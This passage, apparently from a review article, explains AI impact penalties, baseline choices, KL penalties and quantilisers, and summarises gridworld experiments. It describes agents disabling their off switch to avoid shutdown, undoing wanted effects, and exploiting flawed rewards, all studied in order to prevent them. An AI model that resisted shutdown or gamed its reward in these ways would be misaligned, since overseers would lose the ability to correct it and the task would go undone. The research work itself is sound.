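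This basic bonus gives the AI a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, since a future task might involve the food. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that starts from the state the alternative would have produced. The AI earns the bonus for a task only when both agents have completed it, so a task the second agent can never complete earns nothing. If the second agent needs n′ steps, γⁿ becomes γ^max(n, n′).

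Suppose γ is 0.9 and the second agent is three steps from a goal. If the AI is five steps away, its bonus is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it is three steps away, its bonus is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The bonus is the same if the AI is one step away, because it has to wait for the other agent. Relative reachability gives penalties of 0.14, 0 and 0 in these three cases. The bonus and the penalty always add up to 0.73, whatever the AI does. When chance plays no part in the environment, maximising the bonus therefore has the same effect as minimising the relative reachability penalty.

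### Distance-impact penalties

The measures so far can charge the AI repeatedly for the same disturbance if it lasts for several steps. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, propose a penalty whose total depends only on the AI's final impact. Let dₜ be the distance between the actual state and the alternative at step t, by whatever distance measure the designer has chosen. As Naiff and Goel write it, the penalty for each step is

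γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ

Rewards t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as immediate ones, so the total over T steps is

(γd₁ − d₀) + (γ²d₂ − γd₁) + … + (γᵀdᴛ − γᵀ⁻¹dᴛ₋₁)

Each positive term reappears in the next bracket with a minus sign, so everything cancels except γᵀdᴛ − d₀. If the AI starts from the same state as the alternative, d₀ is zero and only γᵀdᴛ remains.

For instance, a robot opens a door, carries a box through it, and closes the door again. The distances after each step are 4, 4 and 1. The last is 1 because the moved box is the only remaining difference. With γ = 0.9, the three penalties are 3.6, −0.4 and −3.1. Their discounted sum is 0.729, which is 0.9³ × 1. Penalizing the robot for the full distance at every step would have given a discounted sum of 8.41.

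The robot can therefore make a temporary mess as long as it cleans up, which suits a task like this one. But a temporary harm also goes unpenalized if the distance returns to zero by the end, even if someone needed the door closed in the meantime. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so if the distance has an upper limit, the total penalty vanishes and doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses.

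### Whether gains should count

The table extends the three-goal example to show what happens when the penalty ignores increases in the AI's ability to achieve goals. The repair and the takeover are illustrative.

| Action | Value of the three goals | Deviation, all change | Deviation, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 4, 5, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The action above | 6, 5, 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Repair a bridge | 5, 6, 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
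| Take over the neighbouring workshops | 40, 50, 10 | 9 | 0 |

A measure that counts only losses gives the takeover no penalty. Counting all change gives the takeover by far the largest deviation, but penalizes the repair as much as an action that wipes out one of the goals.

Turner and colleagues count gains because people must also be able to correct the AI. Suppose the AI expects its operators to shut it down unless it stops them. If it hides in the factory, it keeps its ability to achieve almost every goal, which is a gain compared with being off. A measure that ignores gains gives it no reason to accept the shutdown. In both Turner's and Krakovna's gridworlds, AIs penalized only for losses disabled their off switch in some set-ups where AIs penalized for any change did not.

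Counting gains works only if the comparison extends far enough into the future. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the AI's single auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, and it has two steps in which to disable the off switch. With their discount factor of 0.996, the goal is worth 250 if the AI disables the switch now. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would make the penalty 250, but the AI has to simulate the results of continued inaction to make that comparison.

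Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains in the penalty can hold the AI back from making desirable changes. A designer who mainly fears that the AI will acquire power has good reason to accept that drawback. For a limited robot whose job is to make improvements, a loss-only penalty may be more useful, but it becomes less reliable as the AI grows more capable. Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough AI could have a large impact while keeping its ability to achieve goals, because it has so many actions available. For example, if it can make a new vase in a moment, breaking the old one barely reduces that ability.

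That weakness comes from measuring what *the AI* can do. Damage to people's options counts only if it also affects the AI's own. Limiting the AI's gains in power has a related weakness, since the AI might build another AI to hold the power instead. The twenty billion questions avoid both problems because they are about the world.

### Whether a measure can be neutral about values

Naiff and Goel use a thought experiment of Armstrong's to argue that an impact measure needs information about human values. If they are right, using such a measure doesn't spare the designer one of the hardest parts of specifying an objective. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different in a billion years as a result. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison, so an AI that minimised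 displaced mass might prioritise the orbits over human lives. The measure goes wrong because people care far more about human lives than about the exact positions of planets, and that ranking can't be derived from physics alone.

Turner and colleagues chose AUP's auxiliary goals at random, apparently without having to decide what was relevant. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in one of their gridworlds, and the AI's true goal didn't have to be among them. They explain that this works because goals are correlated. Damage to expensive factory equipment, for instance, makes it harder to produce many different things. However, a gridworld contains only the few objects that its designer put there, such as a crate or a vase, so the designer has already decided what is relevant. Krakovna worries that in the real world, most random goals would be about details like the positions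 of air molecules. Turner has answered that AUP compares abilities instead of states, and that a large gain or loss of power changes the AI's ability to achieve almost any goal. That is a good reason to expect AUP with random goals to detect a takeover, but a weaker reason to expect it to detect a broken vase, which makes little difference to the AI's power over air molecules.

Krakovna doubts that a measure can be both useful and completely neutral, but she thinks it only has to be easier to specify than human values as a whole. The auxiliary goals could, for example, be a broad sample of things people care about instead of a complete list. In the AXRP interview, she added that a separate impact term, learned from information about human preferences, could make the whole reward function easier to interpret. Turner and colleagues describe a practical version, in which a factory robot learns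 to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. These skills later become its auxiliary goals, so any plan that would interfere with the vases, the floor or the equipment incurs a penalty.

How much a measure must reflect human values also depends on its purpose. *low impact versus low side effects*, an essay written after a conversation with Krakovna, considers an AI that cures cancer but also warms the surface of Venus by one degree. People would gladly accept that trade, so a measure of harmful side effects should give the warming very little weight. A measure meant to contain a powerful AI should give it a lot of weight, because only an immensely powerful AI could warm a planet, and the warming would show that containment had failed. A variable can therefore be useful for containment even if nobody values it, as long as harmless actions don't change it. The orbits fail this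 condition because the AI in that example disturbed them without trying to.

Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think that impact is easier to learn than value, in line with Krakovna's standard. The measure has to be accurate mainly for small impacts, because an AI that stays close to the alternative rarely encounters large ones. Overestimating an impact makes the AI less useful but not dangerous. Rough substitutes can also work. For example, people may not care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about.

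Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more about an act's impact than about its value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland momentous, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. When people disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate, so that an act counts as having a large impact if anyone thinks it does. This rule is cautious for two people, but with millions, the AI would have to avoid anything that even one of them considered momentous, which might leave it very little to do.

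## Which default should the AI be compared with?

A deviation measure compares the actual world with a default, and a poor default can make a sensible measure reward damage. Researchers have mostly used three defaults. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action.

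Krakovna and colleagues designed a small scene in which these defaults lead to different behaviour. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The AI gets one reward for taking the vase off the belt. The designer wants it to do that and then leave the vase alone.

The scene lasts 20 steps and the rescue earns 50 points. Suppose the untouched vase breaks at step 5. The deviation is 1 for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and the penalty weight μ is 1. The AI can leave the vase on the belt, take it off at step 2 and keep it safe, or take it off at step 2 and put it back at step 3, in which case the vase breaks at step 7. The table gives the total score of each plan. The rollouts in the last column simulate what would follow if the AI did nothing more.

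| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise, next state only | Stepwise, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | −16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue it and keep it safe | 50 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| Rescue it, then put it back | 36 | 48 | 50 | 20 |

### The starting state and interference

With the starting-state baseline, the AI rescues the vase and keeps it safe, as the designer wants. The vase was whole at the start, so keeping it whole never counts as a deviation.

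In the first row, though, the AI loses 16 points for a breakage it didn't cause, so it would take the vase off the belt even without a reward. This does no harm to a vase, but it would be a problem if the belt were carrying a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. The sushi exists at the start and is gone from step 5 onward, so the AI would again lose 16 points for leaving it alone and none for taking it away from the customer.

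This is interference, where the AI prevents a change that people or nature would otherwise have caused. In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues test for it by removing the reward for the task and keeping only the penalty or bonus for side effects. If any behaviour then scores better than the default behaviour, the AI has an incentive to interfere. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the belt example, because taking the sushi scores 0 and doing nothing scores −16.

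Comparing with the starting state makes sense if people have already arranged the world well and nothing else needs to change. Marklund and colleagues note that people have usually improved the surroundings in which an AI begins work, so the first condition is plausible. But something else usually does need to change. Turner and colleagues observe that even the movement of a clock's hands counts as a departure from the starting state. Naiff and Goel drop this baseline early in their review because a world held that still does not seem desirable.

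The good result with the vase also depends on the task. If the AI earned a one-time reward for mending a vase that was broken at the start, the mended vase would count as a deviation from the default at every later step, so the AI would gain by breaking it again.

### Inaction and offsetting

The inaction baseline removes the incentive to take the sushi. The customer would have eaten it without the AI too, so the empty plate doesn't count as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues generalise this by proving that, in an environment without randomness, no behaviour earns a larger bonus under their future-task method than the default does.

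Comparing the AI with the world without it makes sense if that world is heading somewhere people would accept. Marklund and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. People keep working on their surroundings after the AI arrives, which pushes the world towards states they like. Human preferences also evolved to fit existing conditions, which is why people want the oxygen that the air contains. Marklund and colleagues grade catastrophes on a scale that runs from the value of the world without the AI down to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further down this scale the result falls, the worse the catastrophe.

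The inaction baseline, however, leads to the wrong behaviour with the vase. Without the AI, the vase would be broken from step 5 onwards, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at each of the 16 remaining steps. The AI has already collected its 50 points and can only reduce the penalty by letting the vase break. It scores 48 if it puts the vase back on the belt and 34 if it keeps the vase safe.

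This is offsetting, which happens because the reward comes once but the penalty continues for as long as the effect lasts. A larger penalty weight μ strengthens the incentive to offset, since putting the vase back scores 14μ points more than keeping it safe. At μ = 4, keeping the vase safe scores −14 and putting it back scores 42.

The same logic applies to larger rescues. If an AI deflects an asteroid, almost everything people do afterwards deviates from the world in which the asteroid struck. Naiff and Goel add that the incentive also covers actions the AI took before it had any impact penalty. The incentive does not reflect the harm a reversal would do, which tends to grow with time because other people make decisions that depend on the change.

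### Stepwise comparison and delayed effects

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, the AI compares its chosen action with doing nothing from the same state. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the AI has no accumulated deviation to undo. The AI is penalized only once for each effect and never for doing nothing. This baseline also gives the AI no reason to interfere with the sushi.

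This default is still used because of these advantages. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the same reasons, after rejecting the starting state because comparison with that state penalises changes the AI did not cause.

The comparison makes sense if people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the AI has done. Their adjustments then become part of the new default. If a shopkeeper rearranges the shelves around a crate that the AI delivered last week, the AI has no reason to take the crate back.

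In its simplest form, though, stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. In the third column of the table, the AI gets no penalty for putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase is still whole one step later either way. It also gets no penalty when the vase breaks at step 7, because the vase would have broken then even if the AI had done nothing at that step. An AI could drop a vase from a tall building without penalty for the same reason.

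Rollouts close most of this gap. The AI simulates doing nothing from two states, the one after its action and the one after a no-op, and compares the resulting futures. When it puts the vase back, the vase is broken from step 7 onwards in the first future and intact in the second, so the penalty is 14. The rescue itself incurs a one-time penalty of 16. Keeping the vase safe now scores 34 and putting it back scores 20.

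A designer also has to decide which moments of the two futures to compare. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, so anything that happens after that step goes uncounted. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole simulated future, with earlier moments counting for more:

rollout value = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps into the simulation, V is the state's value for whatever purpose the deviation measure tracks, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards, and γ is 0.9. A vase that never breaks has a rollout value of 1, and a vase that breaks after two steps has a value of 0.19, so the deviation is 0.81. If the vase breaks after ten steps, the deviation is about 0.35, whereas a comparison made only at step 9 would give zero.

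Lindner and colleagues point out that simulated inaction also has a drawback. In the simulation, the AI takes its current action and then does nothing, so a robot planning to jump must assess the jump as if it would not try to land. They suggest simulating the AI's actual policy after the action, instead of inaction.

### When the AI should undo its own actions

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline mishandles some delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an AI that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The AI should therefore close the door behind it, which means undoing one of its own actions.

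Suppose the AI loses 10 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. With the stepwise baseline, it loses the 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because in the simulation the door stays open and the vase falls. Closing the door afterwards doesn't restore them. Once the AI is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door would lose it 1 point for the time, and another 10 for saving the vase if the measure penalizes gains as well as losses, so the AI leaves the door open.

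With the inaction baseline, the default is a house with the door closed and the vase intact. The AI would lose 10 points by walking away and 1 point by closing the door, so it closes the door.

Krakovna has also described a more dangerous case. An AI accelerates a car along a straight road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The AI incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, braking would count as a deviation from the default, which is to roll through the red light.

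These cases show a trade-off. The comparison has to keep referring to a world without the AI's actions to make the AI clean up their delayed effects, but it has to start afresh at each step to stop the AI from reversing what it was asked to achieve. The inaction baseline encourages the AI both to close the door and to destroy the vase it rescued, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

The two cases differ because the vase's survival is the goal of the rescue, while the open door is only a means of getting to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to protect the wanted effects. To do this, the designer rewards the AI in every state where the task is complete, instead of only once. In the belt scene, suppose the AI earns 1 point for each step the vase is off the belt. Keeping the vase safe earns 19 points and brings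 a penalty of 16, for a total of 3. Putting it back earns 1 point and brings a penalty of 2, for a total of −1, so the AI keeps the vase safe.

They argue that this asks nothing unreasonable of the designer, because knowing what counts as a finished task is part of specifying the task. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A state in which the task is complete can still contain side effects. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the AI to accept those side effects.
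- Many tasks have no point of completion and earn rewards along the way.
- An AI that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The last objection seems the most serious. The AI gains nothing from staying switched on after the rescue if it is rewarded only once, but it gains 1 point for every further step if the reward continues. A designer who adopts this remedy to protect a vase may need another safeguard for the off switch.

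For tasks with occasional rewards, Krakovna has suggested a different fix, which is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the AI earns a reward. After the rescue, the default has the vase already off the belt, so putting it back counts as a deviation. The AI opens the front door before it has earned anything, so the closed door remains part of the default until the AI reaches the shop. This handles both the vase and the door, but it needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task, because the comparison would otherwise miss any effects still under way.

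Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The AI would have to leave the direct consequences of reaching its goal alone but could undo anything else. Someone would have to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues do not know how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the AI plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the whole plan with inaction over the same period. The AI would close the door within that period and would have no reason to reverse changes made years ago. However, it could still put the rescued vase back within the period, and the penalty would not cover effects that appear only afterwards.

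### When doing nothing causes a crash

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a reasonable default. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but when an AI is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an AI would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. If the measure counts all change, the AI also incurs a penalty for every step it stays on the road.

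The problem is most obvious with stepwise comparison, where the default at each step is that the driver lets go of the wheel. But Lindner and colleagues note that the ordinary inaction baseline, in which the AI never acts, can fail too. If the AI takes over from a human while the car is moving, nobody is steering in that baseline.

They conclude that the default should be a safe policy, and that designing one for tasks that need continuous control is an unsolved problem. Krakovna and colleagues instead use the default to represent what would happen anyway, good or bad, so that the AI isn't held responsible for outcomes it did not cause. On that view, a default that leads to a bad outcome isn't a mistake. This is convincing when the AI enters a situation that would otherwise have continued without it, but much less so once people depend on the AI, because the crash would happen only because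 they had let the AI drive. A better default for the driver might be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues expect such defaults to be hard to define without reference to the particular task.

In an online exchange with Krakovna, another researcher proposed comparing an agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. Under the stepwise baseline, every other driver has an enormous impact on you by not falling unconscious. But people expect other drivers to drive normally, so they see almost no impact in normal driving and a large one if a driver falls unconscious.

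Krakovna replied that the ordinary inaction baseline already avoids the absurd result, since the comparison would be with a driver who never left the garage. She added that an expectation is also a counterfactual, because someone has to work out how the world would have unfolded as expected. Working that out would require a lot of subjective information that is hard to obtain. A person's expectations may not even be consistent, since someone can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and still feel that it was predictable.

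The other researcher answered that, compared with a world where every driver stayed in the garage, each car in a normal day's traffic would count as an impact because it keeps you from driving at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's period of "inaction" should begin. However, the proposal was meant to explain what people call an impact, and its author did not claim that it would work as a penalty. It seems to be a better explanation than either inaction baseline, but using it as a penalty would require overcoming Krakovna's practical objections, and an AI might also be able to change what people expect of it.

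### The gridworld experiments

Three papers from 2018 to 2020 tested these defaults in gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three defaults with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, the deviation measures based on what the AI can still reach or achieve. They also varied whether the measures counted all change or only losses, and whether a state that takes longer to reach counted as partly lost (discounting). The AI learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. Scores are averages over 20 runs, where 1 is the wanted behaviour and 0 the unwanted one.

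In the sushi world, the AI had to reach a goal square and could get there just as quickly whether or not it took the sushi off the belt. An AI with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, the AI took the sushi and scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility. Under unreachability with that baseline, it left the sushi alone, but only because it could never get back to the starting state, so its penalty was at the maximum whatever it did. All measures did well with both inaction baselines.

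The choice of default made no difference in the box world, where taking the shorter path meant irreversibly pushing a box into a corner. The unreachability measure failed with all three defaults, and the other measures passed with all three.

In the vase world, every measure passed with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. The inaction baseline produced offsetting in most cases. A fourth world had an off switch that would end the episode before the AI reached its goal unless the AI disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues could not test the stepwise baseline there because their method for calculating rollouts assumes that nothing in the environment happens by chance. The table shows how each measure did with the inaction baseline.

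| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all change | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | pass | pass | pass | fail |
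| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all change | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | pass | mixed | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all change | pass | fail | pass | pass |

No measure passed in all four worlds. With relative reachability and attainable utility, every version that counted only losses led the AI to disable its off switch, because staying on is a gain and so wasn't penalized. Counting all change corrected this, but it also penalized the rescued vase as a deviation, which gave the AI a reason to undo the rescue. The undiscounted, losses-only version avoided this offsetting because the AI could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off didn't count as a loss.

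Turner and colleagues removed this conflict by counting all change and using the stepwise baseline. They tested AUP and several variants in five worlds where the AI could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. The AI earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing a side effect, but it did not see the deduction.

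| Agent | Default | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | stepwise, with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, next state only | stepwise | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | stepwise, with rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
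| AUP | starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, losses only | inaction | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Each change to the full method produced the failure the theory predicts. Without rollouts, the AI disabled the switch because the shutdown would come too late to appear in the comparison. The AI blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, and put the vase back when the baseline was inaction. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass in all five worlds if it used the stepwise baseline and counted all change.

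The two papers disagree about whether an AI with a starting-state baseline disables its off switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, the AI left the switch alone under every penalty with this baseline, probably because disabling it was irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the AI disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues also report that the difference between counting losses and counting all change did not appear in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the AI stuck in place instead of ending the episode. The off-switch results therefore depend partly on how the programmers represent a shutdown.

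Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus with only one baseline, inaction. They also tested it without a baseline, and compared both versions with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. With the exact version of the bonus, the agent avoided side effects in the vase and box worlds and in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. It took the sushi once per episode without the baseline and never with it. The reward for reversibility failed in the box world. In the puzzle, where collecting the first coin already forfeited that reward, the agent caused two side effects per episode, as many as with no bonus.

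The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Estimating the bonus with a neural network made the puzzle manageable, but the AI still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the bonus. In the sushi world, adding the baseline to the neural network version reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 instances per episode.

These experiments don't show whether the inaction or the stepwise baseline is better. The vase in the future-task experiments stood still in the AI's path, so the AI had no rescue to undo. None of the three papers includes an experiment on the door example, so the recommendation to return to the inaction baseline is supported only by argument.

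This historical evidence comes from very small worlds, most of which the researchers built to bring out one known failure. A pass means that the AI avoided that failure, which Krakovna and colleagues call a bare minimum. They gave their AI a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to, and Turner and colleagues' planning agents had perfect models and looked nine steps ahead. For each relative reachability test, Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty weight that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the AI could not see. A designer outside a laboratory would not have that score.

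### Defaults and their failures

| Default | Makes sense if | Interference | Offsetting of wanted effects | Delayed effects | When doing nothing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world is already well arranged and should stay as it is | yes | only if the task changes the starting state | counted when they occur | a crash counts as a deviation, but so does ordinary movement |
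| Inaction | the world would develop acceptably without the AI | no | yes, unless the reward continues or the measure ignores the change | counted when they occur, if the task is still running | fails if the AI takes over a process already under way |
| Inaction, restarted at each reward | rewards are occasional and mark finished work | no | no, once the AI has earned the reward | counted, with rollouts at each restart and at the end | fails in the same way as inaction |
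| Stepwise, next state only | people and processes adjust to each action | no | no | missed | fails at every step |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | people and processes adjust to each action | no | no | counted once in advance, with no incentive to prevent them later | fails at every step |

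## What changes when the alternative is another policy's behaviour?

For a car on a winding road, a careful human driver is a more sensible alternative than an AI that does nothing. A designer can use the driver's behaviour as a reference policy and penalise the AI for departing from it. The reference policy could also be an older control program or, for a chatbot, the language model before developers trained it on rewards.

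A reference policy makes the objective compare two ways of acting instead of two worlds. With an inaction default, the AI has to forecast a world it will never observe. With a reference policy, it mostly needs to know how likely that policy would have been to take the same action, and a language model calculates such probabilities whenever it writes. The designer assumes that a policy with an acceptable record rarely causes disasters, and that an AI that behaves much like it will also rarely cause them.

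### The KL penalty

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y is a possible answer, π(y) is the probability that the AI gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives it. The sum is over all possible answers, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the AI favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The AI maximises

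J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the penalty weight, like μ in an impact measure. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives

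J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy scores as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, in which the reference policy is the starting belief about which answers to give and the reward is the evidence.

Unlike a fixed score subtracted from every plan, a reference policy doesn't cancel out, because it gives each answer its own probability.

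Suppose a chatbot can give an ordinary answer, a good one, or an exploit, which is a useless answer that the flawed reward scores very highly. The table shows how often the best policy gives each answer for three values of β.

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | β = 5 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 70% | 65.3% | 52.2% | 3.0% |
| Good | 1 | 29.9% | 34.0% | 36.8% | 3.5% |
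| Exploit | 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.1% | 93.6% |

A policy that always gave the exploit would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. At β = 1, a reward of 10 exceeds that penalty. At β = 5, the penalty is about 35, so the exploit remains rare. But the stronger penalty also limits how often the policy gives the good answer, and no value of β raises that answer's share above about 37%.

The right β also depends on how large the error in the reward is. If the flawed reward gave the exploit 50 points instead of 10, the exploit's share at β = 5 would be about 95%. An answer stays impossible only if the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, language models usually give every possible next word or word fragment some probability, although the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small.

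### How far current training still uses the penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a typical part of training on human preferences. The reference policy is often the same model after it has learned from example answers but before it has trained on rewards. Developers add the penalty because the model may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. They often apply it to each token (a word or word fragment) in an answer, whereas the reward usually arrives only at the end. If the model gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference policy gives it 10%, choosing that token adds β log 5, or about 1.6β, to the penalty.

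Recent methods for more specialised training also use the KL penalty. *LamPO* (2026) trains models to reason and includes the penalty even though it mainly rewards correct final answers, which leaves less room for errors in a learned reward. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, uses the penalty to prevent "exploitative outputs" and damage to the model's language and formatting.

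*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference policy during training, which makes learning more stable while letting the model improve. But it also ties the model less closely to its original behaviour. If training reaches the best policy before each replacement, k rounds with penalty weight β have the same result as one round with weight β/k. In the chatbot example, five rounds at β = 5 would raise the exploit's share to 94%, the same as one round at β = 1.

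These works show that the penalty is still common in textbooks and research methods, but none of them is a leading company's account of how it trains its main models. In October 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues stated in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty of this kind. The later works don't establish whether this remains true or how large a β companies use.

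The KL penalty may also do less than its formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that training with the penalty often differs little from training without it and stopping once the KL divergence reaches a set limit. At the same divergence, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the flawed reward than models trained without it, but no higher on the true reward.

### Quantilisers

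In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her quantiliser as a compromise between imitating a human and maximising a score. The quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by their expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the reference policy takes each. With q = 1 it copies the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the reference policy might take.

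The safety bound takes two steps. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. The kept actions have a total reference probability of q, and dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

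Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. This bound holds for every possible kind of harm, so the designer doesn't have to know which kind might occur.

In the chatbot example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 keeps the exploit and enough of the good answers to make up 10% of the reference policy's behaviour. It gives the exploit 1% of the time (0.001/0.1) and the good answer 99%. If the exploit does 100 units of harm and the other answers do none, the expected harm rises from 0.1 under the reference policy to 1 under the quantiliser. The exploit's share would still be 1% if its reward were 10 million, because only the ranking matters. If the flawed reward ranked the exploit below the good answer, the quantiliser would never give it.

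Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A policy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does would break the bound if that action were the only harmful one. A policy that keeps the bound therefore scores highest by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to this limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantiliser does.

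The limit on harm still depends on the reference policy. If a human would think of a useful plan only once in a million tries, finding it reliably requires a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the human's expected harm. MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. The hidden harms and benefits of a human's actions may roughly cancel out on average, but a quantiliser may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

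*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes this condition precise. Suppose the designer's score leaves out effects that lower the demonstrators' true performance by k on average. If the score can only overestimate an action, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If the score can also underestimate actions without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

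Carey then tested quantilisers on three games with flawed rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in all three: a car stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish line, a hopping robot leaned forward until it fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilisers did better on the true objective in every game. However, only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 in the hopping game clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations, and in the other two games quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only in pinball, so the bound predicted poorly where the method would help. One possible reason is that the agents learned from a limited number of demonstrations and could only approximate a true quantiliser.

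The bound also weakens when the AI makes many separate decisions. Suppose a robot comes to 20 forks, and the reference policy turns left or right at random. The reference policy then follows any particular route about once in a million trips. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 at each fork can double the probability of every turn, so it may follow one harmful route every time. Quantilising over whole routes would at most double that route's probability, but it requires the AI to compare complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to long sequences of decisions and shows that computing the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Its method generalises repeated quantilisation, assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. The robot example violates this assumption because the harm comes from the whole route and not from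 any single turn.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

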